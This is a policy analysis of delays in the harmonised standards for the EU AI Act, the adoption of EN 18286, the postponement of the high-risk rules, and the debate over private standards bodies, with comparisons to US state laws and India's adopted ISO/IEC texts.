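CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the standards by April 2025 but missed that deadline and a second one in August, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request, with a new deadline in August |
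| August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | National bodies and the public comment on EN 18286 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes Regulation 2026/1744, which delays the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | The Official Journal cites EN 18286 |
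| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The emergency measures created a small drafting group and allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the aim was to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The working groups would still receive each draft for final comments before the public enquiry.

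If CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote, they deal with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard, which supports the objections from some JTC 21 experts. A trade union could point out a serious flaw during the enquiry, and the flawed text could still be published. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but that would cause the kind of delay the measures were meant to avoid.

CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The high-risk rules were also due to start in August 2026, and if the standards were late, every provider would have had to interpret the rules alone.

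Legislators then removed much of the time pressure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. It postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months and those for regulated products by a year. Its recitals list late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among the reasons. The new dates make the case for skipping a vote much weaker than it was in October 2025.

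The postponement has a lasting effect on some products. The European Union confirmed that a grace period covers any type and model of high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin. If a vendor sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. AI products often change, but the exemption gives vendors a reason to avoid large improvements.

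The regulation also lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the Act's quality management duty in a simplified way, which only the very smallest firms could do before. Many start-ups may therefore never apply EN 18286 in full.

### What is still missing

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the adoption date of EN 18286 and its citation under Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act. JTC 21 approved the project in October 2024, so the standard took about 21 months, much less time than SC 42 needed for its 21-page report on benchmarking.

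The other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament. These are the main ones.

| Draft | Subject | Article of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| EN 18284 | Data governance | 10 |
| EN 18283 | Bias | 10 |
| EN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 to 14 |
| EN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| EN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

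These drafts cover the properties of the systems themselves. The EU has so far cited a standard on how a provider should organise its compliance, but none on how accurate, robust or fair its product should be. The vendor of a hiring tool can get a presumption of conformity for its procedures, but must still demonstrate compliance itself on everything in the table.

The regulation requires the Commission to request further documents to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

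### Should private committees make these choices?

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised the main objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected the standards bodies to do much of the real rule-making, because the Act's requirements are so broad. Most companies would treat the standards as compulsory, since following one is usually cheaper and safer than interpreting the law themselves. Yet the bodies are private, have little experience with fundamental rights, and write texts that the European Parliament cannot veto.

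A standard that defines how much human oversight is enough for a system that helps decide who gets a loan affects people's rights, but voters cannot remove the committee that writes it. A standard for timestamp formats raises few such concerns.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt set out three options for the committees in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). A committee could answer the ethical questions itself, which would raise the problem of legitimacy. It could include only what everybody already agrees on, which would leave the hard questions to developers and users. Or it could require developers to test their systems, document the results and publish them, so that people with a better claim to decide would have the information they need. The paper favours the last option.

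The committee drafting EN 18228, the European standard on risk, seems to have avoided deciding how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject, leaving that decision to the vendor. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried that committees would have too much power over such questions, but here the vendor, which profits from the tool, has more power than the committee.

The Commission's first answer to the legitimacy objection is that it reviews every standard before citing it. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in early 2026, and CEN and CENELEC must report on their progress every six months. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

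This check matters because a standard without a citation loses its legal effect. But the European Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. It can reject an error limit that is so weak it conflicts with the Act, but it would struggle to reject one of two limits that both count as "appropriate". The Parliament can start an objection but cannot decide the outcome.

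Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", which create the same presumption as a harmonised standard. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or their texts do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time. If the Official Journal later cites a standard on the same subject, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specification.

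The missed deadlines of 2025 met one of these conditions, but legislators moved the dates instead. The European Union lists common specifications among the tools that were late. The Commission would need many of the same experts to write them, so they might not arrive much sooner than the standards. But the Commission would be their author, and it answers to the Parliament. This makes Article 41 most useful for the few questions that are mainly about values, such as the largest acceptable difference between groups, rather than for a full set of technical documents.

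Defenders of the system also point out that harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can comply with the Act by other means if it can justify them. This protects a company with an unusual product, but the company needs lawyers and engineers to make its case. For some biometric systems, a provider can assess its own system only if it applies harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to do the assessment. The choice of whether to follow the standards belongs to the provider, so an applicant who thinks a standard is too weak cannot choose a stricter one.

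### American states

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's standards. Federal law generally directs agencies to use standards from private bodies when they can, instead of writing their own. Several states mention AI standards in their laws, but in quite different ways.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes their approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and agreed industry best practices. The law does not name ISO/IEC 42001 or any other standard, and following a standard creates no presumption that a developer has complied with the law.

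Developers therefore have to write about standards, but the law doesn't require them to meet any. A developer could explain that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 for its general procedures and its own tests for dangerous capabilities. It would have little else to cite, because SC 42 has no document on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. However, the law does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a promise to apply a standard could have legal consequences.

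Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI went further and named ISO/IEC 42001. A company accused of a violation would have had a defence if it had found and corrected the problem through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with the standard, with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or with an equivalent. Even with a certificate, the vendor of the hiring tool would have had to find and fix the unfair results to use this defence.

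The legislature first postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026, it replaced the law with a narrower one on automated decisions, which focuses on notices and human review and is due to apply from January 2027. The best-known American reference to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore never took effect.

Texas has had a similar defence in force since January 2026, when its AI law began to apply. The law protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially following NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. The law does not list the other frameworks that count. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 would be strong candidates, but a company relying on either would have to persuade a court that the standard counts.

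These defences sensibly reward companies for looking for problems, but if a framework lets a company set its own limits, the defence may protect a company that set lax ones. Colorado reduced this risk by requiring the company to correct the violation. The EU's presumption has no such condition, but it covers only standards that the Commission has compared with the law.

### India's adopted texts

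India has adopted several SC 42 documents unchanged as national standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, TS 4213 on measuring classification performance and TR 5469 on functional safety. Adoption adds them to the national catalogue, but Indian standards are normally voluntary.

The government can change this with a quality control order, which makes compliance compulsory for a type of product. It did so for toys in 2020, and the standards toy makers must now meet include texts adopted from ISO. The effects of a similar order for AI would depend heavily on the document it used. An order based on ISO/IEC 42001 would make companies run a management system and set their own limits. One based on TS 4213 would make them test classifiers properly, whatever the results. An order based on TR 5469 would not oblige companies to do anything, because that document contains no requirements.
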